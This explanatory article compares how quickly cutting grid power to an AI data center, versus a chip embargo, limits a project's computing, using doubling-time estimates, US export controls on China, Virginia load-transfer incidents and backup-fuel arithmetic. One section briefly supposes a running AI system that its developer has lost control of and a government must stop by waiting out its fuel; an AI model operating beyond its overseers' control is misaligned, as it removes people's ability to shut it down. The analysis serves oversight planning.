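# Cutting the electricity to an AI data center: how fast it works compared with a chip embargo

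## What does it mean for a cutoff to bind, and why compare electricity with chips?

An AI data center is a building or campus that houses the specialized chips used to train and run AI models. The largest training campuses draw about as much power as a mid-sized city. A data center needs chips, which stay on site once delivered, and a continuous supply of electricity. An outsider who wants to slow or stop an AI project can try to withhold either. A chip embargo is a refusal to supply a project or country with new AI chips or the equipment to make them. Grid disconnection means cutting a site's connection to the public electricity network.

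Both measures act on compute, or computing capacity. In an article on Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Tom's Hardware describes compute as the constraint that ultimately limits self-improving AI. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, names chip fabrication and grid expansion among the things that could cap progress. A data center cannot run for a second without power, so cutting the power may be the fastest way to stop a project, depending on what happens between the decision and the moment the chips stop.

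### Announcing a measure and making it bind

A cutoff binds when it reduces the computing a project can do. A decision, a published rule or an open circuit breaker does not bind while the project can still compute as much as before.

A proposal by PJM Interconnection shows how far apart the announcement and the effect of a cutoff can be. PJM is the biggest grid operator in the United States and balances electricity supply and demand across a region. It proposed to force data centers onto their back-up generators when supply on the grid runs dangerously low, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *US Grid Operator PJM Proposes Forcing Data Center Off Grid During Emergencies*. PJM would notify the utilities, the companies that own the local wires, and they would reduce or transfer the load. The proposal would have no effect until it was in force and a shortage occurred. The data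 centers would then leave the grid but keep computing on their generators. That would satisfy PJM, which wants the load off its network, but the measure would not yet have bound for a government that wants an AI project to stop.

### Stock and flow

Installed compute, the chips a project already has running, is a stock that grows with deliveries and slowly shrinks as chips break down. Electricity is a flow that the site uses as it arrives, apart from a reserve in batteries and fuel. A chip embargo therefore leaves the installed chips running, while cutting the electricity stops them once the reserve runs out.

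The difference fits in one line:

computing done = the smaller of (what the installed chips can do) and (what the available power can run)

Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and needs 150 megawatts to run them, including cooling. A chip embargo changes neither number, so all 100,000 chips are still running the next day. The project loses the chips it had planned to add, and its computing falls a little further short of the plan each month. If the available power instead drops to 75 megawatts, about half the chips have to stop. If it drops to zero, they all stop, but they can start again when the power returns.

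"Binding" therefore means something different in each case. An embargo at first keeps computing below what the project would otherwise have had, and lowers the actual level only as old chips fail. A power cut lowers the actual level as soon as the on-site reserve runs out.

### From the transmission line to the rack

The size of that reserve depends on what stands between the grid and the chips.

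- High-voltage transmission lines carry power from distant plants to the neighborhood of the site.
- At the substation, transformers lower the voltage to a level that the site's own cables can take.
- Switchgear, an assembly of large breakers and switches, distributes the power among the buildings and can isolate any part of the site.
- The uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a set of batteries and electronics, carries the load through the seconds or minutes after the grid fails.
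- Back-up generators, usually diesel, then take over for as long as they have fuel.
- In the racks, the cabinets that hold the chips, power supplies convert the current to the low voltages that processors use.
- Pumps, chillers and fans remove the heat, and if they lose power the chips soon have to slow down or switch off, even if the racks themselves still have electricity.

A utility disconnects a site upstream of its batteries and generators, which are there to keep the computers running when grid power is lost. Operators installed them to protect against storms and equipment faults, but they work the same way when the utility cuts power under a lawful order. Some sites also have their own power plants on the customer's side of the meter, so the utility's breaker may control only part of their supply, or none of it.

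### The time-to-bind sum

For electricity, the delay between deciding on a cutoff and seeing computing fall has three parts:

time to bind = time to issue the order + time to carry it out + endurance

The time to issue the order runs from the decision until someone with the authority has given a valid instruction, including any hearing or court challenge that holds it up. Carrying it out covers the utility's or grid operator's preparations and the switching itself. Endurance is how long the site can run on the energy stored on its premises:

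endurance = usable stored energy ÷ power drawn

A hypothetical site that draws 50 megawatts and has enough fuel to generate 2,100 megawatt-hours of electricity has an endurance of 42 hours. If the order takes five hours to issue and the utility needs one hour to act on it, the time to bind is 48 hours. The operator could extend the site's endurance to 84 hours by idling half the load, but the cutoff would then already have bound in part, because half the computing would have stopped.

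A breaker opens in a fraction of a second, which is why cutting electricity seems fast, but it accounts for almost none of the delay in the example. If a court had suspended the order for a month, the cutoff would have taken a month and two days to bind, however quickly the utility could act.

An embargo has the same first two terms: officials have to write the rule, and then exporters have to stop shipping. Installed chips take the place of stored energy, and they keep working for years, while a fuel tank lasts hours or days.

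### Capability doubling time as a yardstick

A two-day delay is short if AI changes little in two days. Judging delays on a common scale requires a capability doubling time, which is the time a chosen measure of AI ability takes to double.

The usual measure comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and was introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The researchers timed human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then had AI models attempt the same ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how a fitted curve predicts a model's chance of success from the time a human needs. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. It measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long the model can work unattended. In the 2025 paper, the best models had horizons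 of around 110 minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024.

Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. In May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used METR's data to calculate, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Claude Mythos Preview included. A month later, Anthropic put the figure at roughly four months. METR (2026) gave 89 days for the period since 2024 in a January release with a larger task suite, though it corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements that March.

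These estimates are less independent than they seem. AISI derived its 4.2 months from METR's results, and Anthropic's figure probably relies on them too. The separate check is AISI's February 2026 estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time on its own cybersecurity tasks. That estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Two newer models then beat the trend. Four months is a fair working figure.

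At that rate, a two-day delay is under 2% of one doubling. A one-year delay is three doublings, so a project that stayed on trend would end the year with models that handle tasks eight times as long. The table shows the same calculation for the other readings.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Two days, as a share of one doubling | Growth in task length over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR, January 2026, models since 2024 | 2.2% | 17-fold |
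| 4 months | Anthropic, June 2026 | 1.6% | 8-fold |
| 4.7 months | AISI, cybersecurity tasks only | 1.4% | 6-fold |
| 7 months | *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, since 2019 | 0.9% | 3-fold |

The last column varies widely, while the two-day delay makes little difference in any row. A year is about 180 times as long as two days, so the doubling time affects only how much the longer delay matters, not which delay is shorter.

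METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it was then using, because the best models had nearly exhausted its tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", introduced much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially but that models did worse where the work called for judgment. Models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. The four-month doubling in the Newsroom America article comes from METR's original plot.

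*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, carries the uncertainty in the human completion times through to the results. The doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3, but an error that inflates every horizon equally doesn't affect the growth rate. An untested possibility is that METR's harder tasks went to stronger human testers, which could make the doubling time wrong too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks get hardly any harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Successive doublings of the horizon therefore don't represent equal amounts of progress.

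Data on real work pose the most serious challenge to the eightfold figure. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon on tasks inside AI companies at about nine minutes at Google and, after his own adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. He finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would imply. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) does report progress, with its agents' estimated success on research tasks of two to four hours rising from 23% in March to 46% in October. But if Naam is right about the pace, the eightfold figure is too high for the work that matters most to an AI developer.

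Evidence from Anthropic points the other way. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal research and estimated that its models' scores on a broad capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI assistance and rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of it to higher spending and other inputs. The disagreement matters because the eightfold figure assumes that a project stays on trend all year, and a project under embargo would have to do that with the chips it already has.

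### Two situations

People discuss cutting the power in two quite different situations, and the delay means something different in each.

In one situation, outsiders want to restrain a developer that wants to continue. The outsiders may be other governments or the developer's own. Voluntary restraint has influential opponents. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a worldwide voluntary slowdown in 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him, but President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not, The Indian Express reports. A developer that expects a cutoff can store more fuel, build its own generation, stockpile chips and go to court. It can also look for a friendly host, meaning the country or state where a data center stands and whose authorities govern its power supply. Doublings are a sensible unit here because the outsiders want to limit how far the project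 gets before the measure binds.

In the other situation, a host government has to stop a system that its developer cannot or will not stop. Anthropic itself warns that AI systems able to build their own successors might increase the risk of humans losing control. A doubling time is of little help here, because what matters is the harm a running system could do in the next hour. Backup power that lasts 42 hours is negligible compared with a four-month doubling time, but it could be far too long in an emergency. If the developer has lost control but wants to help, it can shut down its own generators, which removes most of those 42 hours. If it refuses, the government has to wait for the fuel to run out. A chip embargo would not help, because the system is already running on installed chips.

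## How long does a chip embargo take to slow a project that already has its chips?

An embargo takes away a project's growth, so its effect has to be measured against the same project left alone.

Suppose a project would have doubled its compute every D months, and an embargo stops all additions but leaves every installed chip running. After t months the project would have had 2^(t/D) times its starting compute. It still has only what it started with, so its share of the compute it would have had is

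share = 2^(−t/D)

To estimate D, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, added up the AI chips sold each quarter, measured in H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would give the same computing power). The compute sold has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months (six to eight, at 90% confidence). With D at seven months, the project has 74% of its intended compute after three months, 50% after seven and 30% after a year. After two days, by which time the power cut in the earlier example had stopped everything, the project is less than 1% short of that compute.

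Other values of D are defensible. Chip sales surged in 2023, and Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the compute sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. Leading developers have grown faster than the market. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI has grown about fourfold a year, and Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year.

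| What is growing | Growth per year | D | Share after 3 months | After 7 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute sold worldwide, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months | 79% | 58% | 40% | 16% |
| Compute sold worldwide, since 2022 | 3.3× | 7 months | 74% | 50% | 30% | 9% |
| OpenAI's compute, 2023 to 2025 | 4× | 6 months | 71% | 45% | 25% | 6% |
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months | 67% | 39% | 20% | 4% |

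In every row, the project still has at least two-thirds of its intended compute after three months. Epoch tentatively estimates that OpenAI had about 400,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later. If those estimates are right, a complete embargo starting on 1 January 2025 would have left OpenAI with roughly a quarter of the compute it actually had at the end of that year.

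All this assumes that growth would have continued. If money, construction or electricity would have slowed the project anyway, the embargo takes away less than the table shows. Epoch expects frontier developers either to slow down within a few years or to absorb most of the world's AI compute.

### How quickly installed chips fail

The formula also treats installed chips as if they lasted forever. Chips do fail, but most failures lead to a restart rather than a permanently broken chip.

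*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports that a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Hardware caused 78% of them, or about 0.65 interruptions per server per year. Assuming eight GPUs per server, a common design, the job would have lost about 8% of its GPUs in a year if every hardware interruption had destroyed one. The real loss must be well below that, because automatic restarts resolved many of the faults. The job still spent 95% to 97% of its time on effective training.

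Old chips can hold up well too. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a year of running 128 second-hand V100s, a GPU that Nvidia launched in 2017. The operators logged 58 incidents, but only eight required replacing a part: five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU. The paper divides all eight by the 128 GPUs to get a failure rate of 6.25% a year, but the rate for GPUs alone is under 1%. The sample is small, and the operators tested the chips before installing them, so a typical fleet of that age may do worse.

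A year of losses at rate w adds a second factor to the formula:

share = 2^(−t/D) × (1 − w)^(t/12)

Chip failures hardly matter over the first year or two of an embargo. At a failure rate of 6.25% a year, the one-year share falls from 30% to 29%, and the installed stock would take almost 11 years to halve. This assumes the failure rate stays constant, which is optimistic for aging equipment.

That conclusion depends on repairs. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware faults, cites IBM for failure rates of 2% to 5% a month on its AI clusters, with many failures needing vendor repair. An embargo that also cut off repairs and spare parts could make some of those faults permanent. If all of them became permanent, the stock would halve in 14 to 34 months, and the one-year share would be 16% to 24%. Those are worst cases, since operators can strip broken servers for parts and fix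 some faults themselves.

Failures also force a project to hold some working chips in reserve. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) found that each server with GPUs was available 99.5% of the time on Delta, a University of Illinois system with 1,168 GPUs. The paper projected that larger systems would need 5% to 20% spare capacity to keep running through failures. A project that cannot buy spares has to take them from the chips it already owns.

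### Stockpiles, rented chips and better algorithms

A project that expects an embargo can buy ahead. If its warehouse holds a fraction s of its installed compute, it can stay on its planned path for

delay = D × log2(1 + s)

If D is seven months, a stockpile a quarter the size of the installed base lasts a little over two months, and one as large as the installed base lasts seven months. To last 14 months, the stockpile must be three times the installed base, because each further seven months needs twice as many chips as the last. Stockpiling enough chips for a few months is therefore cheap, but stockpiling enough for years is expensive, and the chips become outdated in storage.

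Even a project that has not prepared may have chips on the way. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold around 20 million H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI estimates that only about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. If an embargo blocked new sales but let existing orders through, that backlog would still arrive over the following three to six months. The lag may be shrinking. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, reported about three months between delivery and use in May 2025, and only weeks by the end of that year.

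Renting may be a bigger problem for whoever imposes the embargo. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute from cloud companies, and in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its rival xAI. That deal didn't require moving any chips, so an embargo that stops shipments to a developer but still lets cloud companies serve it might not prevent a similar deal. The supply is large, because the five best-resourced AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google and Meta could also reassign chips internally, since much of their compute runs advertising, recommendations and, in Google's case, services for cloud customers.

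A project that can neither buy nor rent more chips can still benefit from better algorithms, because its developer can keep researching and training new models on the chips it has. The formula gives the project's share of compute, which is different from its share of ability. According to Epoch AI, the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. An embargoed project would miss the part of that fall that comes from cheaper hardware, but the rest would still let it get more from its existing chips.

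### Dependence on new chips, parts and memory

An embargo slows a project sooner if the project needs the next generation of chips. Newer chips improve more at running agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, than their raw computing power suggests, because these tasks depend heavily on memory and on the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. A project that had planned to grow at those rates but was cut off for that year would have ended it with 38% of its intended compute and only 22% of its intended capacity to run agents.

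Chips go out of date long before they wear out, because newer ones outnumber and outperform them. Epoch AI finds that, as Nvidia's sales have grown, older generations have tended to make up less than half of the total computing power of its chips about four years after their introduction.

Memory may be a weak point, but the evidence conflicts. In the 32,000-GPU job, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside an AI processor, caused 23% of interruptions, more than any other component. But on Delta, Cui and colleagues found GPU memory more than 30 times as reliable as the rest of the GPU hardware. Their data came mainly from an older generation of chips, which may explain the difference. For a project that tries to make its own chips, though, memory is clearly the scarce part, as it has been in China.

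### The US controls on chips for China

The main real-world case is the US controls on China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) sets out their history. The first rules covered chipmaking equipment and individual companies, including Huawei, which the US put on a restricted list in 2019. In October 2022 the Commerce Department extended the controls to advanced chips in general, and in October 2023 it tightened them. In April 2025 it required a license for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. Washington lifted the H20 restriction that July, but China then limited imports of the chip. By April 2026 the US controls had loosened again, at least on paper.

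The 2022 rule still let Nvidia sell China the A800 and H800, versions of its leading chips with slower chip-to-chip connections. Epoch AI's data show that Nvidia sold about 237,000 of them, equal to about 155,000 H100-equivalents, before sales ended in late 2023. China then imported H20s totaling about 220,000 H100-equivalents before the April 2025 rule. So in its first year, the embargo probably did more to change which chips China bought than to stop it from buying them.

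Smuggling made up for part of what the later rules blocked. Epoch's central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch combined two methods. The first adds up diversions that prosecutors and journalists have alleged, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. In the largest case, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The second method multiplies the number of vendors in China's gray market by the volume each one handles. The two medians are fairly close, at 530,000 and 700,000, but both methods rely on guesses about unobserved smuggling. Epoch puts the share of diversion that comes to light at anywhere from 10% to 80%.

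Trade records also suggest smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Chinese companies don't always need to smuggle chips, because US rules generally allow them to rent chips in other countries, with some restrictions on users and purposes.

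Stockpiles delayed the embargo's effect on China's own chip production, and the restrictions on foreign components are only now reaching full strength. A teardown of Huawei's best AI chip of 2025 found processor dies from Taiwan's TSMC and memory from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of both in 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI assumes that the stock runs out in 2026. Even with these parts, it expects Huawei to produce only 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, against Nvidia's 23 million. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

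Despite these leaks, China has much less compute than the United States. If smuggled chips make up a third of its total, China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, not much more than OpenAI alone. Since 2022, about 10% of the world's AI compute has ended up in China and 72% in the United States, counting chips made in China. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center.

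### From missing chips to weaker models

A country with 10% of the world's compute is almost three doublings behind one with 72%. At seven months per doubling, that is a lag of about 20 months. The measured gaps between models are much smaller.

In May 2026, Epoch AI used its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, to compare the best closed models with the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It found that the open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January. Its earlier estimate was three months. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind. On a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, open models were about seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

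These figures compare open models with closed ones, which is a reasonable proxy for comparing China with the United States because many of the strongest open models are Chinese. But a Chinese company could have a better model that it has not released. The 20-month figure is also rough, because it covers whole countries and a developer can concentrate a small national supply on a few projects. Still, the contrast suggests that a chip shortage takes longer to affect models than data centers.

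The controls are not the only cause of the remaining gap. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they would probably have bought fewer chips even in an open market, though their lower revenue may itself be partly an effect of having fewer chips. China's own limits on the H20 also reduced supply. Software is another handicap. Epoch AI describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years. Nobody can observe how the same companies would have done without the controls.

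### Why an embargo matters more than its slow start suggests

An embargo grows more effective the longer it lasts. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects, for example, that the Horinger site will grow from 81,000 H100-equivalents to 141,000 by early 2028, less than a doubling. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and at that pace it would at least quadruple over the same period.

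The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, similarly argues for keeping the controls because China's demand for compute is growing so fast that its shortage will get worse. It overstates the case by claiming that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's chip production by 2027 would leave the company below half of Nvidia's output. On Epoch's figures, a 26-fold increase would match everything Nvidia makes in 2026. But the more modest claim about the shortage holds up. Epoch estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable HBM in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

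Lost growth is also hard to recover. If D is seven months, a project that adds no chips for 14 months ends up with a quarter of its intended compute. To catch up, it has to buy three times its installed base, then wait for delivery and installation while the intended total keeps growing. It also has to make up for the models it couldn't train in the meantime. After a power cut, by contrast, the chips can restart once the power is back.

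An embargo that needs years to take full effect has to stay in place that long, and the government that imposed it can undo it much more easily than its target can. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would supply more compute than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Epoch counts each H200 as one H100-equivalent, so those exports would more than double the compute China had at the end of 2025.

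## How long does a data center keep computing after it loses the grid?

Stored energy delays the effect of a power cut, much as installed chips delay the effect of an embargo. A data center's owner decides how much energy to store long before anyone orders a cutoff, and the amount can range from almost nothing to several days' supply. Three accidents in Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, show what happens when many sites need their backup systems at once.

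### The Northern Virginia accidents

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, a device that protects against surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt power line. Automatic controls shut the line off and then tried several times to restore it, which caused six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second, but voltage in the area fell to between 25% and 40% of normal. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, described the consequences in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

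Many of the data centers had controls that counted the dips. Such controls typically move a site to backup power after three dips within a minute, and the site stays there until someone reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours. In total, the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand across some 60 connection points, which lost between 2 and 85 megawatts each (Bauer 2025, *Data Center Event*).

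With that demand gone, the grid had more power than it needed. Its frequency, normally 60 hertz, rose to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle, while voltage reached 1.07 times its normal level. Dominion Energy, the local utility, said at NERC's *Emerging Large Loads Technical Conference* (2026) that its operators had switched off nine capacitor banks, which raise voltage, within seven minutes.

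Blunt and Hiller (2026) reported in *A New Threat to Power Grids* that about 40 data centers switched to backup power on 17 February 2025, after another high-voltage line malfunctioned. PJM puts the lost demand at about 1,500 megawatts, but NERC's chief engineer gave 1,800, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*. The sites probably stayed off the grid for more than three hours, since Dominion gives that time for the first two events in its series, and Blunt and Hiller call the February accident the second of its kind in Virginia. Neither PJM nor Dominion gives a peak frequency for it. Rice, an engineer at Dominion, writes in *Utility Perspective of Large Digital Loads* that the recent events caused voltage spikes that operators had to correct manually.

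The largest event came at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026. A conductor on a 230-kilovolt line pulled free of its fitting, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the fitting overheat. PJM and Dominion presented their preliminary findings two weeks later, in Wharton's *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026). The first 2,970 megawatts of demand left the grid 24 seconds after the line opened. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to leave.

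PJM's total load fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts, and frequency peaked at 60.092 hertz. Operators took nine minutes to bring the imbalance back within limits. Capacitor banks tripped automatically and operators made further adjustments, which brought the voltage down. The data centers returned to the grid within 30 minutes. The two waves add up to 4,069 megawatts, while PJM's load fell by 3,779, but by either figure this event was at least twice as large as the earlier two.

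Dominion reports several more transfers of 500 megawatts or more since July 2024, and in most of them the bulk of the load returned within 15 minutes. Ireland's grid operator, EirGrid, had seen three transfers by May 2025, the largest involving 321 megawatts, according to CIGRE USNC (2025), the US committee of an international association of power engineers.

### Leaving the grid without losing the computers

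No utility cut off these sites. NERC found that in July 2024 the customers' own protection systems disconnected all of the lost load, and in July 2026 the utility's equipment isolated only the faulty line. Dominion found that some data centers stayed on grid power during the faults, regardless of how close they were to them.

The computers should have kept running in each case. Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services writing in a personal capacity, describes the switch to backup power in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*. A static switch operates in a fraction of a cycle, the UPS draws on its batteries, and the generators receive a signal to start. The facility keeps computing without losing a transaction, which its operator considers a success.

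This evidence is indirect because PJM and Dominion measured how much power the sites drew from the grid, which can fall to zero whether or not the computers are running. A government that ordered a cutoff would have the same problem. The utility could confirm that its breaker was open, but someone would have to check the site or its generators to learn whether the cutoff had begun to limit computing.

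The accidents also give little evidence of how long data centers can run without the grid. The grid was available again within minutes, and the sites returned when their controls or their staff reconnected them. In July 2024, the sites stayed off the grid for three hours because reconnecting required a manual reset, so they could run for at least that long. The accidents do show that backup power works on a very large scale. In July 2026, nearly four gigawatts of demand moved to it in under two minutes. However, most of that demand probably came from ordinary cloud computing, and not all of the largest AI training campuses have the same equipment.

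### From the UPS to the generators

The UPS determines how a site gets through the first moments. NERC's review describes three designs:

- A centralized UPS uses a bank of batteries to support a block of typically 2 to 5 megawatts.
- A rack-level UPS does the same for a single cabinet, at around 3 to 4 kilowatts per unit.
- A diesel rotary UPS keeps a heavy flywheel spinning. When grid power fails, the flywheel drives an electrical generator for long enough to start a diesel engine, which then takes over.

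After a brief fault, the battery designs normally return to the grid automatically. Schneider Electric, which makes UPS equipment, told the NERC conference that a UPS on its older settings waits for one second of stable voltage and then shifts the load back over ten seconds. A diesel rotary system usually stays on its engine until someone transfers the load manually. Whether a site returns to the grid in seconds or hours therefore depends on its mix of equipment and any controls that count voltage dips.

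Manufacturers and regulators are trying to keep data centers connected through short faults. New firmware lets some Schneider models draw on the grid and the battery together when voltage falls to between 50% and 85% of normal. Savalia notes that new rules on riding through faults took effect in Texas on 1 August 2026. These changes should make accidents like the Virginia ones rarer, but they would make little difference to a deliberate cutoff, because Schneider's updated equipment still switches fully to batteries during a long interruption.

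Cooling needs backup too, especially in Microsoft's newest AI data centers, where a rack draws about 140 kilowatts and turns nearly all of it into heat. A site can keep computing only as long as it can both power and cool its chips.

### Why batteries alone don't last

Suppose a campus draws one gigawatt, including cooling, and its UPS can carry the full load for five minutes. The batteries then hold

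1,000 megawatts × (5 ÷ 60) hours = 83 megawatt-hours

If the generators fail to start, all computing stops after those five minutes. Issuing the order may take longer than that, even in an emergency.

An operator could install much larger batteries. Battery plants that store solar power for the evening commonly deliver their full output for two to four hours. Supplying one gigawatt for four hours takes 4,000 megawatt-hours, about 48 times as much as the five-minute UPS holds. In the earlier example, where the order took five hours to issue and the utility needed another hour, a four-hour battery would bring the time to bind to ten hours.

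A battery also can't recharge after the site loses the grid unless there is generation on site, so without it the site has only the charge already stored. Diesel lasts longer, partly because a tank of fuel holds a lot of energy and partly because trucks can refill it.

### Diesel for a one-gigawatt site

A gallon of diesel contains about 40 kilowatt-hours of heat. A large generator turns roughly 35% of that into electricity, so each gallon yields around 14 kilowatt-hours.

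A one-gigawatt site uses 24 gigawatt-hours a day, so its daily fuel consumption is

24,000,000 kilowatt-hours × 0.07 gallons = 1.68 million gallons

A road tanker carries about 8,000 gallons. Replacing a day's fuel would take 210 tankers, or one every seven minutes. The site would also need more than 330 generators of three megawatts each, a common size, not counting spares.

The Uptime Institute's tier standard for certifying data centers requires at least 12 hours of fuel on site. Commercial operators often advertise 24 to 72 hours and sign contracts for priority deliveries. The one-gigawatt site would need 840,000 gallons to run for 12 hours and about 5 million to run for 72. Conventional data centers are smaller, so their owners can store this many hours of fuel fairly easily. The hypothetical 50-megawatt site would need about 147,000 gallons, or 18 tanker loads, to run for 42 hours.

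Data centers used much less fuel in the Virginia accidents. If generators supplied 1,260 megawatts for three hours in July 2024, they burned about 265,000 gallons of diesel. Supplying 3,800 megawatts for half an hour in July 2026 would have taken about 133,000 gallons at most. Neither event would have strained data centers that each had 12 hours of fuel.

Deliveries extend endurance, by an amount that depends on how they compare with consumption:

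endurance = fuel stored ÷ (fuel burned per day − fuel delivered per day)

If the one-gigawatt site starts with two days' fuel and receives 105 tanker loads a day, the deliveries cover half of what it burns, so the fuel lasts four days. If all 210 loads arrive every day, the site can run until the generators need repair. A cutoff order that also covered fuel deliveries would limit the site to two days.

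When Hurricane Sandy flooded Lower Manhattan in 2012, water disabled the basement pumps that fed generators higher up in some data center buildings. At 75 Broad Street, employees and customers of the hosting company Peer 1 kept the site running by carrying diesel up 17 flights of stairs in buckets. At 33 Whitehall Street, the fuel pumps also failed, and the hosting company Datagram went down, taking BuzzFeed, Gawker and The Huffington Post offline.

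The bucket brigade worked because the generators needed little fuel. A gigawatt campus burns almost 1,200 gallons a minute. At that rate, storage tanks, pumps and road access matter as much as how much fuel the region has, and a hurricane or a lawful restriction on deliveries would affect a large campus sooner than a small one.

### Running fewer chips for longer

An operator can make its fuel last longer by idling chips, as in the 50-megawatt example. If the site's total power draw fell in proportion, running a tenth of the chips would make the fuel last ten times as long.

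In practice, some of the load is fixed. Networks, storage, pumps and lighting need power however many chips are working, and servers that are idle but still switched on use power as well. If f is the fixed share of the full load and x is the share of chips still running, the site draws

share of full power = f + (1 − f) × x

Its fuel lasts longer by a factor of one divided by that number. The table shows a site that has enough fuel for 48 hours at full load and keeps 10% of its chips running. The last column compares the total computing the site gets from that fuel with what it would get by running every chip until the fuel ran out.

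| Fixed share of full load | Power draw with 10% of chips running | Endurance | Total computing from the same fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 20 days | 100% |
| 10% | 19% | 10.5 days | 53% |
| 20% | 28% | 7.1 days | 36% |
| 30% | 37% | 5.4 days | 27% |

Endurance rises tenfold only in the first row. With a fixed share of 10%, it rises about fivefold, and with 30%, less than threefold. The operator can reduce the fixed load by closing whole halls along with their cooling, instead of idling a few racks in each one. The operator also has to shut down surplus generators, because diesel engines use more fuel per kilowatt-hour when they run far below their rated output.

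Running at reduced load makes the fuel last longer, but it doesn't increase the total amount of computing beyond what the same fuel could have supplied at full load. A site with 48 hours of fuel at full load and no deliveries therefore has at most the equivalent of 48 hours of full-scale computing left. To stretch the fuel, the developer would have to give up large training runs first, since they need most of the chips at once.

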